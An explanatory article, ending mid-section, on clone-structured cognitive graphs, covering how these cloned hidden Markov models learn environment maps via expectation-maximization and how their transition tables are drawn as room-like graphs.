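# Clone-structured cognitive graphs: learned world models that can be drawn and inspected

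## What is a clone-structured cognitive graph?

A clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) is a statistical model that learns the layout of an environment from a stream of observations and actions, without being given coordinates or a floor plan. Researchers at the AI company Vicarious proposed it in 2021 as an account of how the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, builds its maps. A CSCG is a hidden Markov model with one severe restriction. It learns a table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. When that table is drawn as a graph, with a dot for each hidden state and a line for each likely move, the result often looks like the room the data came from.

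### Cognitive maps and aliasing

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in the 1940s to explain how rats behaved in mazes. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that rats that had explored a maze could infer shortcuts to a reward and find a new route when an old one was blocked. That is hard to explain if a rat learns only which turn to make at which stimulus. Tolman suggested that the brain holds an internal model of the world, which lets the animal predict the consequences of its actions, even on routes it has never taken. According to *Re-charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, the term came to mean an explicitly map-like representation only in a separate revival in the 1970s.

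By then, the hippocampus was a candidate location for the map. In 1971 the neuroscientist John O'Keefe discovered place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Experimenters find a cell's place field, the area in which it fires, by plotting its activity on a plan of the arena. The Nobel Assembly (2014) gave O'Keefe half of that year's prize in medicine and described the positioning system that he and his fellow laureates had found as an "inner GPS".

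That phrase is misleading as a description of how an animal comes to know its location. Dileep George, one of the CSCG's inventors, pointed out in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2022), *Treating space as a sequence*, that no part of the brain receives coordinates. Sights, smells and touches arrive one after another as the animal moves, and it has to work out its location from them.

Different places or situations can produce the same observation, as when one stretch of grey corridor looks like the next. This problem is called aliasing. One test room in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) has 48 locations and only four colours, so each colour appears at a dozen locations on average. The agent learns very little from seeing red alone, so it has to rely on context. It may learn a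 good deal from having seen two blues and stepped left just before the red. Aliasing also occurs outside space. In the interview, George gives the example of the word "bank", whose meaning depends on whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

### From Markov chains to clones

A Markov chain is one of the simplest probabilistic models of a sequence. It has a set of states and, for each state, a probability of moving to each possible next state. In a first-order chain over observations, the states are the observations themselves, and the next observation depends only on the current one. Fitting such a chain only requires counting how often each observation is followed by each possible next one.

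Suppose the data contain two sequences, A-C-E and B-C-D, equally often. In the counts, A and B always lead to C, and C leads to E half of the time and to D the other half. The chain has no record of what came before C, so after A and C it gives D a probability of one half. It therefore gives A-C-E, A-C-D, B-C-E and B-C-D a probability of one quarter each, although A-C-D and B-C-E never occur in the data.

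We can fix this by splitting C into two copies, C₁ and C₂. C₁ follows A and leads to E, while C₂ follows B and leads to D. The next state still depends only on the current one, but the current state now also shows which state came before. The chain therefore gives each real sequence a probability of one half and gives the sequences that never occur a probability of zero. C₁ and C₂ are called clones of C because they produce the same observation and differ only in their connections.

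Place cells behave similarly. In a T-shaped maze, a rat that alternates between left and right turns passes through the same stem each time. Some hippocampal neurons, known as splitter cells, fire much more in the stem on one kind of trip than on the other. The stem corresponds to C in the earlier example, and a CSCG trained on the two routes learns separate clones for it.

A model that used a separate clone for every context would memorise the data, so a useful model also has to merge contexts. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) gives a variant in which D occurs in three contexts: A-D-E, B-D-E and C-D-F. Two clones of D are enough, because E follows D whether A or B came before it. Each clone therefore represents a set of histories with the same future.

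Those histories can be long. In *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs*, Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues (2019) built a toy machine with 24 internal states in which a 0 guarantees a 1 eight steps later, and a 2 guarantees a 3, regardless of the random symbols in between. Modeling this takes only two clones per symbol, with no explicit memory of the last eight steps. Each symbol in the middle has one clone for runs that began with a 0 and another for runs that began with a 2, so each clone passes the information to the next until the final symbol is predicted.

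### Hidden states and fixed emissions

An observer who sees only the letters cannot tell C₁ from C₂, so the clones are the hidden states of a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is a Markov chain in which an observer sees only what the current state emits at each step. Let $z_n$ be the hidden state at step $n$ and $x_n$ the observation. Three sets of probabilities define the model: $P(z_1)$, the probability of starting in each state; $P(z_{n+1}\mid z_n)$, the transition matrix; and $P(x_n\mid z_n)$, the emission matrix, which gives the probability that a given state produces a given observation.

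In an ordinary HMM, any hidden state may emit any observation, and training has to learn the transitions and emissions together. The cloned HMM of Dedieu and colleagues fixes the emissions before training. Each hidden state always produces the same observation, and several hidden states share each observation. Apart from the starting probabilities, the model learns only its transition matrix. For a given number of states, this makes it less expressive than an ordinary HMM, but Dedieu and colleagues note that any HMM can be rewritten as a cloned HMM with more states.

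Fixing each state's observation in advance has two effects that matter for inspecting the model. First, every node of the learned graph is labeled with its observation. Second, each incoming observation rules out every state except its own clones, and only the transitions can then distinguish among those. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) makes the second point when it describes state inference in a CSCG as driven entirely by the model's dynamics.

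The modeller has to choose how many clones each observation gets before training begins. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* objects to this, and adds that the learning rules of such models are hard to map onto biological processes because they generally need information that is not available locally at the connection being changed. George and colleagues, by contrast, treat the fixed number of clones as a bottleneck that makes training use them sparingly, and they argue that a known form of synaptic plasticity closely approximates expectation-maximization, their training procedure.

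### Adding actions

A CSCG is a cloned HMM that also takes in what the agent does. The agent's experience is a sequence $x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{N-1}, x_N$, in which each $a_n$ is the action between one observation and the next. Both are bare integers. The data record that action 0 happened, with no hint that action 0 means "go north". Write $\mathbf{x}$ for all the observations together, $\mathbf{a}$ for all the actions, and $\mathbf{z}$ for one possible path through the hidden states. The probability that George and colleagues define for such a sequence is then

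$$P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})=\sum_{\mathbf{z}}\,P(z_1)\,P(z_2,a_1\mid z_1)\,P(z_3,a_2\mid z_2)\cdots P(z_N,a_{N-1}\mid z_{N-1}).$$

Here $N$ is the length of the sequence. The sum runs over the paths in which each $z_n$ belongs to $C(x_n)$, the set of clones of the observation at step $n$, so it covers exactly the hidden paths that could have produced the observations. For each path, $P(z_1)$ is the probability of starting at its first clone. Each later factor is the probability that an agent in state $z_n$ takes action $a_n$ and lands in state $z_{n+1}$. There is no emission term because a clone in $C(x_n)$ emits $x_n$ with probability one and any other state emits it with probability zero.

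In the A-C-E example, which has no actions, the sum has two terms because two hidden paths match what the observer saw, one through C₁ and one through C₂. The path through C₁ has probability ½ × 1 × 1 and the path through C₂ has probability ½ × 0 × 0, so the total is ½, as found above.

Raju and colleagues write the factor for each step differently, as $P(z_{n+1}\mid z_n,a_n)\,P(a_n\mid z_n)$, which is the same quantity by the product rule of probability. The first part describes where an action leads from the current state, which depends on the world, and the second describes how often the agent takes that action there. In most of the experiments the agent moves at random, so the second part reflects little more than which moves are possible. George and colleagues consider even this useful, since the model learns which actions are feasible in a given state.

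The same table is also a graph, called the latent graph. Each clone is a node, and each transition with appreciable probability is an arrow labelled with its action. Two nodes may have several arrows between them, one for each action that leads from the first to the second, so the graph is a directed multigraph. Its definition doesn't include distance, angle or dimension, so if a learned graph looks like a flat grid, the flatness came from the data or from how the graph was drawn.

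### Where the idea came from

Cloning began as a method for compressing files. In *Data Compression Using Dynamic Markov Modelling*, Cormack and Horspool (1987) built Markov models of binary messages as the messages came in, using them to predict the next character and store only the information needed to correct the predictions. Their algorithm starts with a small chain and clones a state once it has been reached often enough through one transition and often enough through others. Researchers in several other fields later came up with the same idea, including those who study the structure of birdsong.

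But splitting one state at a time is greedy, and George and colleagues report that the number of clones grows out of control on sequences where only some stretches have long-range structure. In 2019, Dedieu and colleagues instead allocated all the clones at the start and used a standard training algorithm to determine how they were used. They were interested mainly in text, and tested the model on predicting English one character at a time. Two years later George and colleagues, an overlapping group, added actions, gave the model its present initials, CSCG, and used it to model the hippocampus. Other laboratories have since used it too, and *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* compares it with recordings from mice as they learn.

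In 2022, Raju and colleagues changed "cognitive" to "causal" and called the model a clone-structured *causal* graph. The journal version of *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2024, *Science Advances*) kept the new name, and recent papers mostly use it too. Both names refer to the same model.

The claim that a CSCG is causal is fairly modest. Raju and colleagues state that the model supports causal semantics in the sense of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory separates seeing that something happened from making it happen. In a CSCG, the agent can make actions happen, and $P(z_{n+1}\mid z_n,a_n)$ is meant to describe what would follow if it took a given action in a given state. This interpretation is sound within the model because an action depends only on the current hidden state, so once that state is known, no other hidden factor can influence both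 the choice of action and its result. But if training has left one clone representing two different places, the guarantee no longer holds for the actual world.

Raju and colleagues also use the term "soft intervention" for a move to a new room with the same layout. A soft intervention alters one mechanism in a system without fixing the value of any variable. Here that mechanism is the emission matrix. The model keeps its transitions and relearns which observation goes with which node. An arrow from one clone to another still means that some action leads from one situation to another, not that one variable causes another, as in a causal diagram where an arrow runs from smoking to cancer.

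### In what sense it is a world model

In AI, a "world model" is a learned model of an environment that predicts what will come next. The survey *Graph World Models* (2026) gives a formal version with two components. A vision module compresses each raw observation into a code. A memory module predicts the next code from the current one, the latest action and the history so far.

A CSCG fits this definition fairly well. Where the input is continuous, such as an image, a vector quantizer (a component that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of symbols) serves as the vision module. In the simplest tests, the observations are already symbols, so no quantizer is needed. The memory is a set of probabilities over clones, updated at every step, and the model uses its transition matrix to predict what comes next. It also uses this matrix to plan, by inferring the actions that lead from the current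 clone to a goal.

The survey's narrower term, "graph world model", fits CSCGs less well, because it refers to a model that constructs a graph of a particular moment from an observation or a latent state. A CSCG's graph covers all possible moments, and the present is a single node in it or a probability distribution over several nodes. Each node has to represent the whole situation, without separate parts for the agent's position, the state of a door or the time of day.

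### What readable would mean

In 2019, Dedieu and colleagues criticized the "inscrutable internal representations" of recurrent neural networks, then the preferred tool for predicting sequences. In 2021, George and colleagues ended their discussion by saying that they expected CSCGs, by contrast, to be a way to produce "explicit representations that are easy to interpret and manipulate" for multimodal sequential data in general, not only for rats navigating rooms.

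The early pictures do support them, but nearly all of these pictures show small worlds, typically like the 48-location room. Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences*, still describe the successes of the original method as belonging to "relatively small environments", with the route to richer input unclear. A room on a grid is also unusually easy to draw and read, because it is flat, no location has more than four neighbours, and everybody already knows how to read a floor plan. The pictures might be readable because the model stores everything it has learned about the environment in a single labelled table. Or they might be readable because they show rooms, in which case another model trained on the same rooms could look as clear, and a CSCG trained on something less room-like could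 look like a tangle.

"Readable" is also too loose a word for deciding this, because it covers at least three properties that can come apart.

Recovery is how closely the latent graph matches the true connections of the environment, and it can be measured wherever the experimenter knows those connections. Nikzad and colleagues assign each hidden state to the place where it is most often active, then compare the learned edges with the true ones. Precision is the share of learned connections that exist in the environment, recall is the share of real connections that the model learned, and F1 combines the two. They also report clone purity, which is the share of each state's activity that falls at its most frequent place, averaged over states.

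A graph is legible if a person can look at the drawing and say what its parts stand for. Good recovery does not guarantee legibility. A perfect graph of a city with a hundred thousand junctions would have perfect precision and recall, but it would be too dense to read on paper. Even the graph of a small room can score well and still be hard to read. If the model uses two clones for one location, both can be perfectly pure, and the edge scores merge them before counting, so the duplicate lowers neither score. But a person looking at the drawing sees two dots and has to work out that they are the same place.

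A drawing of a model is faithful if it shows what the model itself uses to predict and plan. Nikzad and colleagues emphasize that CSCGs have an advantage here because the transition matrix *is* the map, whereas for most neural networks an analyst has to extract a map afterwards, and the network may work in some other way. However, this advantage applies to the full matrix, and a drawing usually leaves some of the matrix out. The advantage also does not extend to every picture that researchers make from a CSCG. For example, they can compute a place field for a clone, just as for a neuron, by plotting its activity on a plan of the room. The result is often tidy and persuasive, but the experimenter supplies the plan. Raju and colleagues call interpreting such a plot in terms of location "purely an interpretive convenience", since the agent cannot derive a place field from its own activity and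 does not need one to find its way.

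## How does the model learn its graph?

Training a CSCG means finding a transition table that makes the recorded observations and actions as probable as possible. If the data recorded which clone was active at each step, one could compute the table by counting how often each clone led to each other clone under each action and dividing by the totals. But the data record only that the agent saw red, not which of red's 20 clones was active, and inferring the active clone requires the transition table, which has not been learned yet.

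Expectation-maximization (EM) gets around this circle by starting with a random table. It uses the table to infer which clones were probably active, builds a better table from those inferences, and repeats. For hidden Markov models, this procedure is also called the Baum-Welch algorithm.

### What the designer fixes in advance

The designer has to choose the alphabet, which is the list of symbols that can appear as observations. EM can't add a symbol later, and it treats two symbols as entirely different even if they stand for nearly identical shades of grey.

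The designer also sets the clone budget, the number of clones for each symbol. George and colleagues used 20 per symbol in most of their experiments and 40 for a maze of 16 rooms, while Raju and colleagues used 50 for a 7-by-7 room. Dedieu and colleagues suggest allocating clones in proportion to how often each symbol appears, because in the extreme case, memorising a sequence outright, each symbol needs one clone for every time it occurs.

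### One round of EM

The table's entry $T(u,a,v)$ is the probability that an agent in clone $u$ takes action $a$ and lands in clone $v$. As before, $C(x_n)$ is the set of clones of the observation at step $n$. Each round has four steps.

The first is a forward pass through the data:

$$\alpha_1(u)=P(z_1=u),\qquad \alpha_{n+1}(v)=\sum_{u\in C(x_n)}\alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v).$$

The forward message $\alpha_n(u)$ is the joint probability of everything the agent has seen and done up to step $n$ and of its being in clone $u$ at that step. To get the message for a clone $v$ at the next step, the algorithm multiplies $\alpha_n(u)$ by the probability of the move from $u$ to $v$, and adds up the results over every clone $u$ the agent might have been in.

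The second step is a backward pass that starts from the end of the data:

$$\beta_N(u)=1,\qquad \beta_n(u)=\sum_{v\in C(x_{n+1})}T(u,a_n,v)\,\beta_{n+1}(v).$$

The backward message $\beta_n(u)$ is the probability of everything that happens after step $n$, given that the agent was in clone $u$ then. The backward pass lets later evidence settle an earlier ambiguity. If the agent sees red and reaches a distinctive corner three steps later, the corner helps show which red clone the agent was in. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* contrasts this with the usual learning method in its field, which updates beliefs as observations arrive and doesn't go back to revise them.

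The third step combines the two messages into expected transition counts:

$$\xi_n(u,v)=\frac{\alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v)\,\beta_{n+1}(v)}{P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the whole recording, summed over all paths that go from $u$ to $v$ at step $n$. Dividing it by the total probability of the recording gives the probability, given the recording, that the agent went from $u$ to $v$ at that step. If this is 0.7, the step adds 0.7 to the count for that transition.

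The last step turns the counts back into probabilities:

$$T_{\text{new}}(u,a,v)=\frac{\sum_{n:\,a_n=a}\xi_n(u,v)}{\sum_{n}\sum_{v'}\xi_n(u,v')}.$$

The numerator is the expected number of times the agent took action $a$ in $u$ and landed in $v$. The denominator is the expected number of departures from $u$ under any action to any clone. This row normalisation makes the probabilities of all the arrows leaving a clone sum to one. The new starting probability of each clone $u$ is $\alpha_1(u)\beta_1(u)/P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})$, the inferred chance that the agent began there.

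The first three steps make up the "expectation" half of EM and the fourth is the "maximization" half.

### How two clones separate

The sequences A-C-E and B-C-D from the previous section illustrate this. There are no actions, and each sequence makes up half the data. Suppose the random starting table sends A to C₁ with probability 0.6 and to C₂ with probability 0.4, with these probabilities reversed for B. Both clones lead to D or E with probability 0.5 each, so knowing which clone is active does not yet help predict what comes next.

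For A-C-E, the forward message at C₁ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and at C₂ it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The backward messages are both 0.5, the probability of going on to E. The products are 0.15 and 0.10, so C₁ gets 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 of the credit for this sequence. By the same arithmetic, C₁ gets 0.4 of the credit for B-C-D.

Normalising the expected counts turns a slight difference between the clones in where the agent came from into a slight difference in where it goes next. For one copy of each sequence, C₁ has 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 expected visit, and 0.6 of that visit goes on to E. The probability of E after C₁ therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and after C₂ it falls to 0.4.

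In the second round, the two preferences reinforce each other. The products for A-C-E are now 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so C₁'s share rises to 0.18/0.26, or 0.69.

| Round | Share of A-C-E credited to C₁ | Probability of A-C-E at the start of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.362 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.464 |

After the fifth round, the model gives A-C-E a probability of 0.498, close to the best possible value of 0.5. The probability changes slowly at first and then very fast, because each round from the second onwards squares the odds in favour of C₁: 1.5 to 1, then 2.25, 5.06, 25.6 and 657.

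If every probability starts at 0.5, the clones never separate, because each clone gets half of the credit for each sequence and normalisation returns 0.5 everywhere. Training therefore starts from random values, which makes the numbering of the clones arbitrary. If the starting values had made A slightly more likely to lead to C₂, the clones would have swapped roles and the graph would have been just as good.

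### Why fixed emissions make training cheaper

In an ordinary HMM, the algorithm goes through every pair of states at every step, so one round takes on the order of $H^2N$ operations for $H$ hidden states and $N$ steps. In a cloned HMM with $M$ clones per symbol, the sums above cover only the $M^2$ pairs that fit the observations at steps $n$ and $n+1$, so one round takes on the order of $M^2N$ operations.

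For one 6-by-8 room, George and colleagues used 360 hidden states, with 20 clones per symbol, so each step involves 400 pairs of states instead of 129,600. Adding symbols to the alphabet increases $H$ but not $M$, so it doesn't increase computing time. Memory use can still grow, because the table can have on the order of $H^2$ entries, but the algorithm doesn't need to store the block for any two symbols that never occur in succession.

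The saving shrinks as aliasing gets worse. In a world with 1,000 locations and only four colours, at least one colour needs 250 or more clones for every location to have its own.

### Poor solutions and how to avoid them

EM never makes the data less probable from one round to the next. But it can get stuck at a table that small changes won't improve, even though a very different table would be much better.

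Dedieu and colleagues found this with their toy machine, in which the first symbol of each stretch determines the last. Two clones per symbol are enough in principle, but with that number standard EM averaged 0.556 bits per symbol over ten runs, with almost no variation between them, when the optimum was 0.444. (Bits per symbol measure how badly a model predicts, so lower is better.) The gap is one ninth of a bit per symbol, or one bit per nine-symbol stretch, which is exactly the loss from guessing between two equally likely endings. The model had apparently learned everything except the link between the first and last symbols.

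One remedy is to supply more clones than the problem needs. This probably helps because training can assign a spare clone to a context that lacks one, without first displacing another context. In a second task, the model had to predict matched brackets and parentheses. Three clones were enough in principle for the easier version, but standard EM needed at least six.

Another remedy is online EM, which updates the table after each short batch of data and doesn't wait for a full pass. It keeps a running total of expected counts,

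$$A^{(b)}=\lambda A^{(b-1)}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{n\in\text{batch }b}\xi_n,$$

and normalises the rows of $A^{(b)}$ to get the table for the next batch. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old counts fade. With batches of 400 symbols and $\lambda=0.9$, online EM reached 0.446 on the toy machine, almost the optimum, and it solved the easier bracket task with four clones. It isn't always better, however. On the largest bracket task, with up to 100 clones per symbol, standard EM scored 1.191 bits and online EM 1.240. Online EM has two other uses, which George and colleagues point out: it can handle a stream too long to store, and it can adapt when the world changes.

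The third remedy is to try again. George and colleagues report using 1,000 random restarts for their 16-room maze.

Dedieu and colleagues proved that EM approaches the best table at a geometric rate, up to a residual error that shrinks with more data. But the guarantee is local, and it assumes, among other things, that every clone has some chance of moving directly to every other. In a room, nearly all such moves are impossible. So the theorem gives little reason to expect training to work in the cases where people most want to read the graph, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

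### Pseudocounts and the clean-up stage

In practice, George and colleagues add a small constant $\kappa$, the pseudocount, to every expected count before normalising:

$$T_{\text{new}}(u,a,v)=\frac{\kappa+\sum_{n:\,a_n=a}\xi_n(u,v)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{v'}\left(\kappa+\sum_{n:\,a_n=a'}\xi_n(u,v')\right)}.$$

Their pseudocounts include 0.002 and 0.01. The pseudocount gives every transition at least a tiny probability, so a trained model never assigns zero probability to a new sequence because it contains one unfamiliar move. They also found that the pseudocount improves convergence and helps eliminate redundant clones.

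The pseudocount also shrinks duplicate clones. With 360 states, four actions and a pseudocount of 0.002, each row gets 360 × 4 × 0.002 = 2.88 imaginary counts. In a 50,000-step walk around 48 locations, a clone that represents a whole location has about 1,000 real counts, so only about 0.3% of its outgoing probability goes to arbitrary jumps. For a duplicate clone with three real counts, the share is about half. This makes the duplicate's predictions worse, so the next round assigns more of its counts to the main clone, and the duplicate shrinks further.

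The pseudocount puts every possible arrow in the graph, which makes the graph harder to inspect. George and colleagues therefore suggest running EM again without the pseudocount, starting from the table that the first run found.

They also use Viterbi training to clean up the result. Viterbi decoding finds the most probable path through the clones. It works like the forward pass, but keeps only the most probable route into each clone instead of adding up the probabilities of all the routes. Viterbi training alternates between decoding the data and recounting the transitions along the decoded path, so at each step a possible transition counts as one or zero rather than a fraction.

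In the A-C-E example, Viterbi training would have finished in one round, assigning the entire sequence to C₁ because it leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Assigning everything to the leading clone is risky at the start, when the lead comes from the random initial table, but useful at the end, when only small traces of wrong answers remain. For one room, up to 100 rounds of EM produced a nearly perfect graph, and Viterbi training with the pseudocount set to zero then removed the last duplicates.

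Decoding can also prune the model by keeping only the states that the maximum-likelihood paths use, as *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023) describes. In the room with 360 clones, decoding used only 48, one for each location.

### Training by gradient descent

Nikzad and colleagues replaced EM with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A gradient step could push a probability below zero or make a row add up to more than one. They avoid this by storing an unrestricted number for each entry and converting each row to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the numbers and divides them by their sum. The model runs the forward pass, and the optimiser adjusts the stored numbers to reduce the loss

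$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})\in\mathcal{B}}\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{a}),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of recorded episodes. The loss is low when the model finds the observations probable, given the actions.

This is nearly the same goal as before, but the loss takes the actions as given. Each clone has a separate row for each action, so the table no longer records which actions the agent tends to take there.

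Gradient descent and EM both use expected counts to adjust the table. For any entry, the gradient of the log-probability is the expected count of that transition minus the count that the current table would predict from the number of visits to the row. The gradient is zero when the table matches its own expected counts, which is also when EM stops. EM jumps straight to the matching table, while gradient descent takes small steps towards it. Because both methods stop under the same condition, switching to gradient descent doesn't in itself remove the poor solutions. Nikzad and colleagues switched because gradients can flow back into a neural network that turns images into symbols, which lets the two parts learn together.

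### Two objections

One objection is that the brain couldn't learn by EM, because the backward message depends on events long after the two clones were active. Rikhye, Guntupalli and colleagues called EM "not very biologically plausible" in *Memorize-Generalize* (2019), two years before several of them published the main CSCG paper.

George and colleagues propose spike-timing-dependent plasticity as a good approximation to EM. In this mechanism, a synapse changes according to the order and timing of spikes in the two neurons it connects. They cite *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, which shows that, under a suitable rule, a synapse's strength comes to encode the probability that the sending neuron has just fired, given that the receiving neuron fires. But that result is about the connections that bring in sensory input,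 while a CSCG's map is in the connections between clones.

Kappel, Nessler and Maass (2014), in *STDP Installs in Winner-Take-All Circuits an Online Approximation to Hidden Markov Model*, come closer, because they apply such a rule to both kinds of connection. They show that if the network already has the right hidden states, the rule carries out the maximization half of EM exactly. The expectation half is weaker because the network picks each state from the past alone, with no backward pass. They call the result a "weak but well defined approximation".

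Without the backward pass, the E in the A-C-E example arrives too late to affect the choice of clone, so on average C₁ gets 0.6 of the credit for A-C-E in every round, and the clones stop separating. The approximation can still be good enough for simple tasks. In a simulation with four sequences that all contained the same "delay" symbol, separate groups of neurons came to represent the symbol in each sequence. For harder tasks, Kappel and colleagues add a global signal that lets the synapses change only after the network has produced an acceptable run of states. This brings learning closer to true EM, but it requires presenting each sequence several times, and the rule is no longer purely local.

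Rikhye and colleagues used a different method. Their model first memorises a sequence and is given a small probability of jumping to any clone. It then decodes further data one symbol at a time and adds each newly found transition to its counts. On canary songs, this did slightly worse than EM. "Well approximated" is therefore too strong for what these studies support, and the case for CSCGs as an account of how the brain learns is weaker than the case for them as an account of what it has learned. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a readable map.

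The objection about clone numbers matters to both. Setting the number by hand assumes part of what the model is supposed to learn. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* describes a chicken-and-egg problem: an animal must learn the task to find out that it needs two copies of a state, but it needs the two copies to learn the task.

The usual reply is that the number of clones only has to be large enough, because training leaves the surplus unused and pruning removes it. The model of the room, which used 48 of its 360 clones, supports this. But it also complicates the claim of George and colleagues that limiting the number of clones keeps the model compact. With 360 clones, the model can't memorise 50,000 steps, but it can easily use several clones for one location. Dedieu and colleagues say that EM tends to overuse clones. If the finished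 graph has one node per place, that is due in large part to the pseudocount and the clean-up.

Gradient training doesn't remove the need to choose the number of clones in advance either. For a 6-by-6 room with 16 identical interior cells, Nikzad and colleagues gave the interior symbol 20 clones and the others four each. The model recovered the same map with 57 states as it had with 201, but choosing the clone counts required knowing that the interior symbol was so common. They leave adding clones as needed to future work.

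The model in *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (Dzhivelikian and Panov, 2025) doesn't fix the number of states in advance. It creates a new state whenever its stored transitions fail to predict the next observation, and later groups states that lead to similar futures. This works well only if the groups are already fairly large and mostly correct before merging begins. Dzhivelikian and Panov call this requirement a fundamental problem because the agent doesn't know which of its states belong to the same place.

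## How is a learned transition table turned into a picture of a room?

A trained CSCG is a table of numbers that contains no positions. For the 48-location room with 360 clones and four actions, the table has 360 × 360 × 4 = 518,400 entries. George and colleagues published a picture of it that shows about 48 coloured dots joined in a 6-by-8 grid. To make such a picture, researchers first choose which entries to leave out, and then a general-purpose drawing program positions the dots.

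### Choosing the dots and lines

The dots are the clones that appear on the Viterbi-decoded path through a recorded walk: 48 of the 360 in this room.

The lines take more work, because the table has a separate block of entries for each action and a picture usually has room for only one line between two dots. Adding up the entries for all the actions gives

$$W(u,v)=\sum_a T(u,a,v),$$

the probability that an agent in clone $u$ goes to clone $v$ next, whatever action it takes. In the gradient-trained model of Nikzad and colleagues, each action has its own row of probabilities, so they take the largest entry instead of the sum. Either way, the lines lose their action labels, which the model needs for planning. A person looking at the picture can see that two locations are adjacent, but not which action leads from one to the other.

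Only 82 of the 1,128 pairs formed by the 48 dots are neighbours in a 6-by-8 grid, so most of the possible lines are spurious. But the pseudocount gives every transition some probability, so drawing a line for every non-zero entry would join every dot to every other. Raju and colleagues draw the non-zero transitions, which only works if the table contains exact zeros. George and colleagues get exact zeros by finishing the training without a pseudocount. The alternative is to leave the table unchanged and hide every line whose transition probability is below some cutoff.

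Each clone has a fixed observation, so its dot can be coloured by what the agent senses there, without outside knowledge. This works well with four observations but badly with many. In one 7-by-7 room, Raju and colleagues compared an agent that sensed only the colour of its square with one that saw a small patch of floor around it and had to turn before moving in a new direction. The first agent had nine possible observations and the second had 117, too many to tell apart by colour. The second agent's model also learned four clones for each location, one for each direction the agent could face, so each dot in its graph represents both a position and a heading.

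### How the dots get their positions

George and colleagues turned the table into a graph with their own Python scripts and drew it with python-igraph, a standard library. Their methods section doesn't name the layout algorithm. If the user doesn't choose one, igraph picks one based on the number of nodes and edges. igraph's *Visualisation of graphs* lists several "force-directed" layouts, which treat the graph as a physical object and let it settle.

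*Spring Embedders and Force Directed Graph Drawing Algorithms* (Kobourov, 2012) describes a simple early graph-drawing algorithm that Peter Eades published in 1984. It treats each node as a steel ring and each edge as a spring between two rings. Rings with no spring between them repel each other. The algorithm puts the rings in random places, calculates the force on each one, moves each a little in the direction of its force, and repeats. Eades used 100 repetitions. Connected nodes end up close together and the rest spread out.

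An algorithm that Kamada and Kawai published in 1989 makes it easier to see why a room comes out looking like a room. It tries to make the distance between any two nodes on the page proportional to the number of steps between them in the graph. If $p_i$ is the position of node $i$ on the page, and $d_{ij}$ is the smallest number of edges that lead from node $i$ to node $j$, the algorithm looks for positions that minimise

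$$E=\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{K}{d_{ij}^2}\,\bigl(|p_i-p_j|-L\,d_{ij}\bigr)^2.$$

Here $L$ is the desired length of one edge and $K$ sets the overall strength of the springs. A spring connects every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge. Its natural length is $L$ times the number of steps between the two nodes. Dividing by $d_{ij}^2$ makes the springs between distant nodes weaker.

If four locations are joined in a ring and $L=1$, neighbours should be 1 apart and opposite locations 2 apart. No flat drawing can achieve this, since a square with sides of 1 has diagonals of 1.41. The best compromise is a square with sides of about 1.08 and diagonals of about 1.53. A squashed diamond with the same sides would be worse, because flattening the square shortens one diagonal by more than it lengthens the other. A grid consists of many such rings side by side. The algorithm pushes each ring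 towards a square, and the longer springs keep the grid from folding over.

The result is a slightly distorted floor plan. Opposite corners of the 6-by-8 room are 12 steps apart but only 8.6 units apart in a straight line, so the layout tends to stretch the corners outwards. The drawing resembles the room because, on an open floor, the number of steps between two places is a rough guide to the distance between them. Where it isn't, the drawing reflects the number of steps. If a lift took an agent from the ground floor to the tenth in one step, the drawing would show the two floors side by side.

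The energy depends only on distances between nodes, so a rotated or mirror-image drawing has the same energy as the original. The program therefore can't determine which way is north, or whether it has drawn the room as seen from above or below.

The choice of lines affects the position of every dot. If training left a single false line between opposite corners, they would be one step apart instead of 12, and the layout would pull them together and bend the whole drawing. If every dot had a line to every other, all the distances would be one step and the layout would contain no information about the room.

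A correct graph can also produce a bad drawing. Kobourov explains that the basic methods often settle in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement improves, and that they give poor results for graphs with more than a few hundred nodes. Later methods handle larger graphs by drawing a simplified version first and then adding the detail. Redrawing a tangled graph from several random starts is a quick way to check whether the problem comes from the layout or the model, because a fold caused by the layout will probably move or disappear, while a false connection will remain.

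### Pictures that start from the floor plan

Two other kinds of picture in CSCG papers look similar, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has learned a map, because the experimenter supplies the layout.

In one kind of picture, the experimenter draws each clone at its true location. Nikzad and colleagues do this in the middle row of a figure, without the connections, and show the freely drawn graph in the row below. The middle row shows whether locations that look the same have separate clones, but not whether the model has learned how the locations connect, since the dots would form a neat grid even if every transition were wrong.

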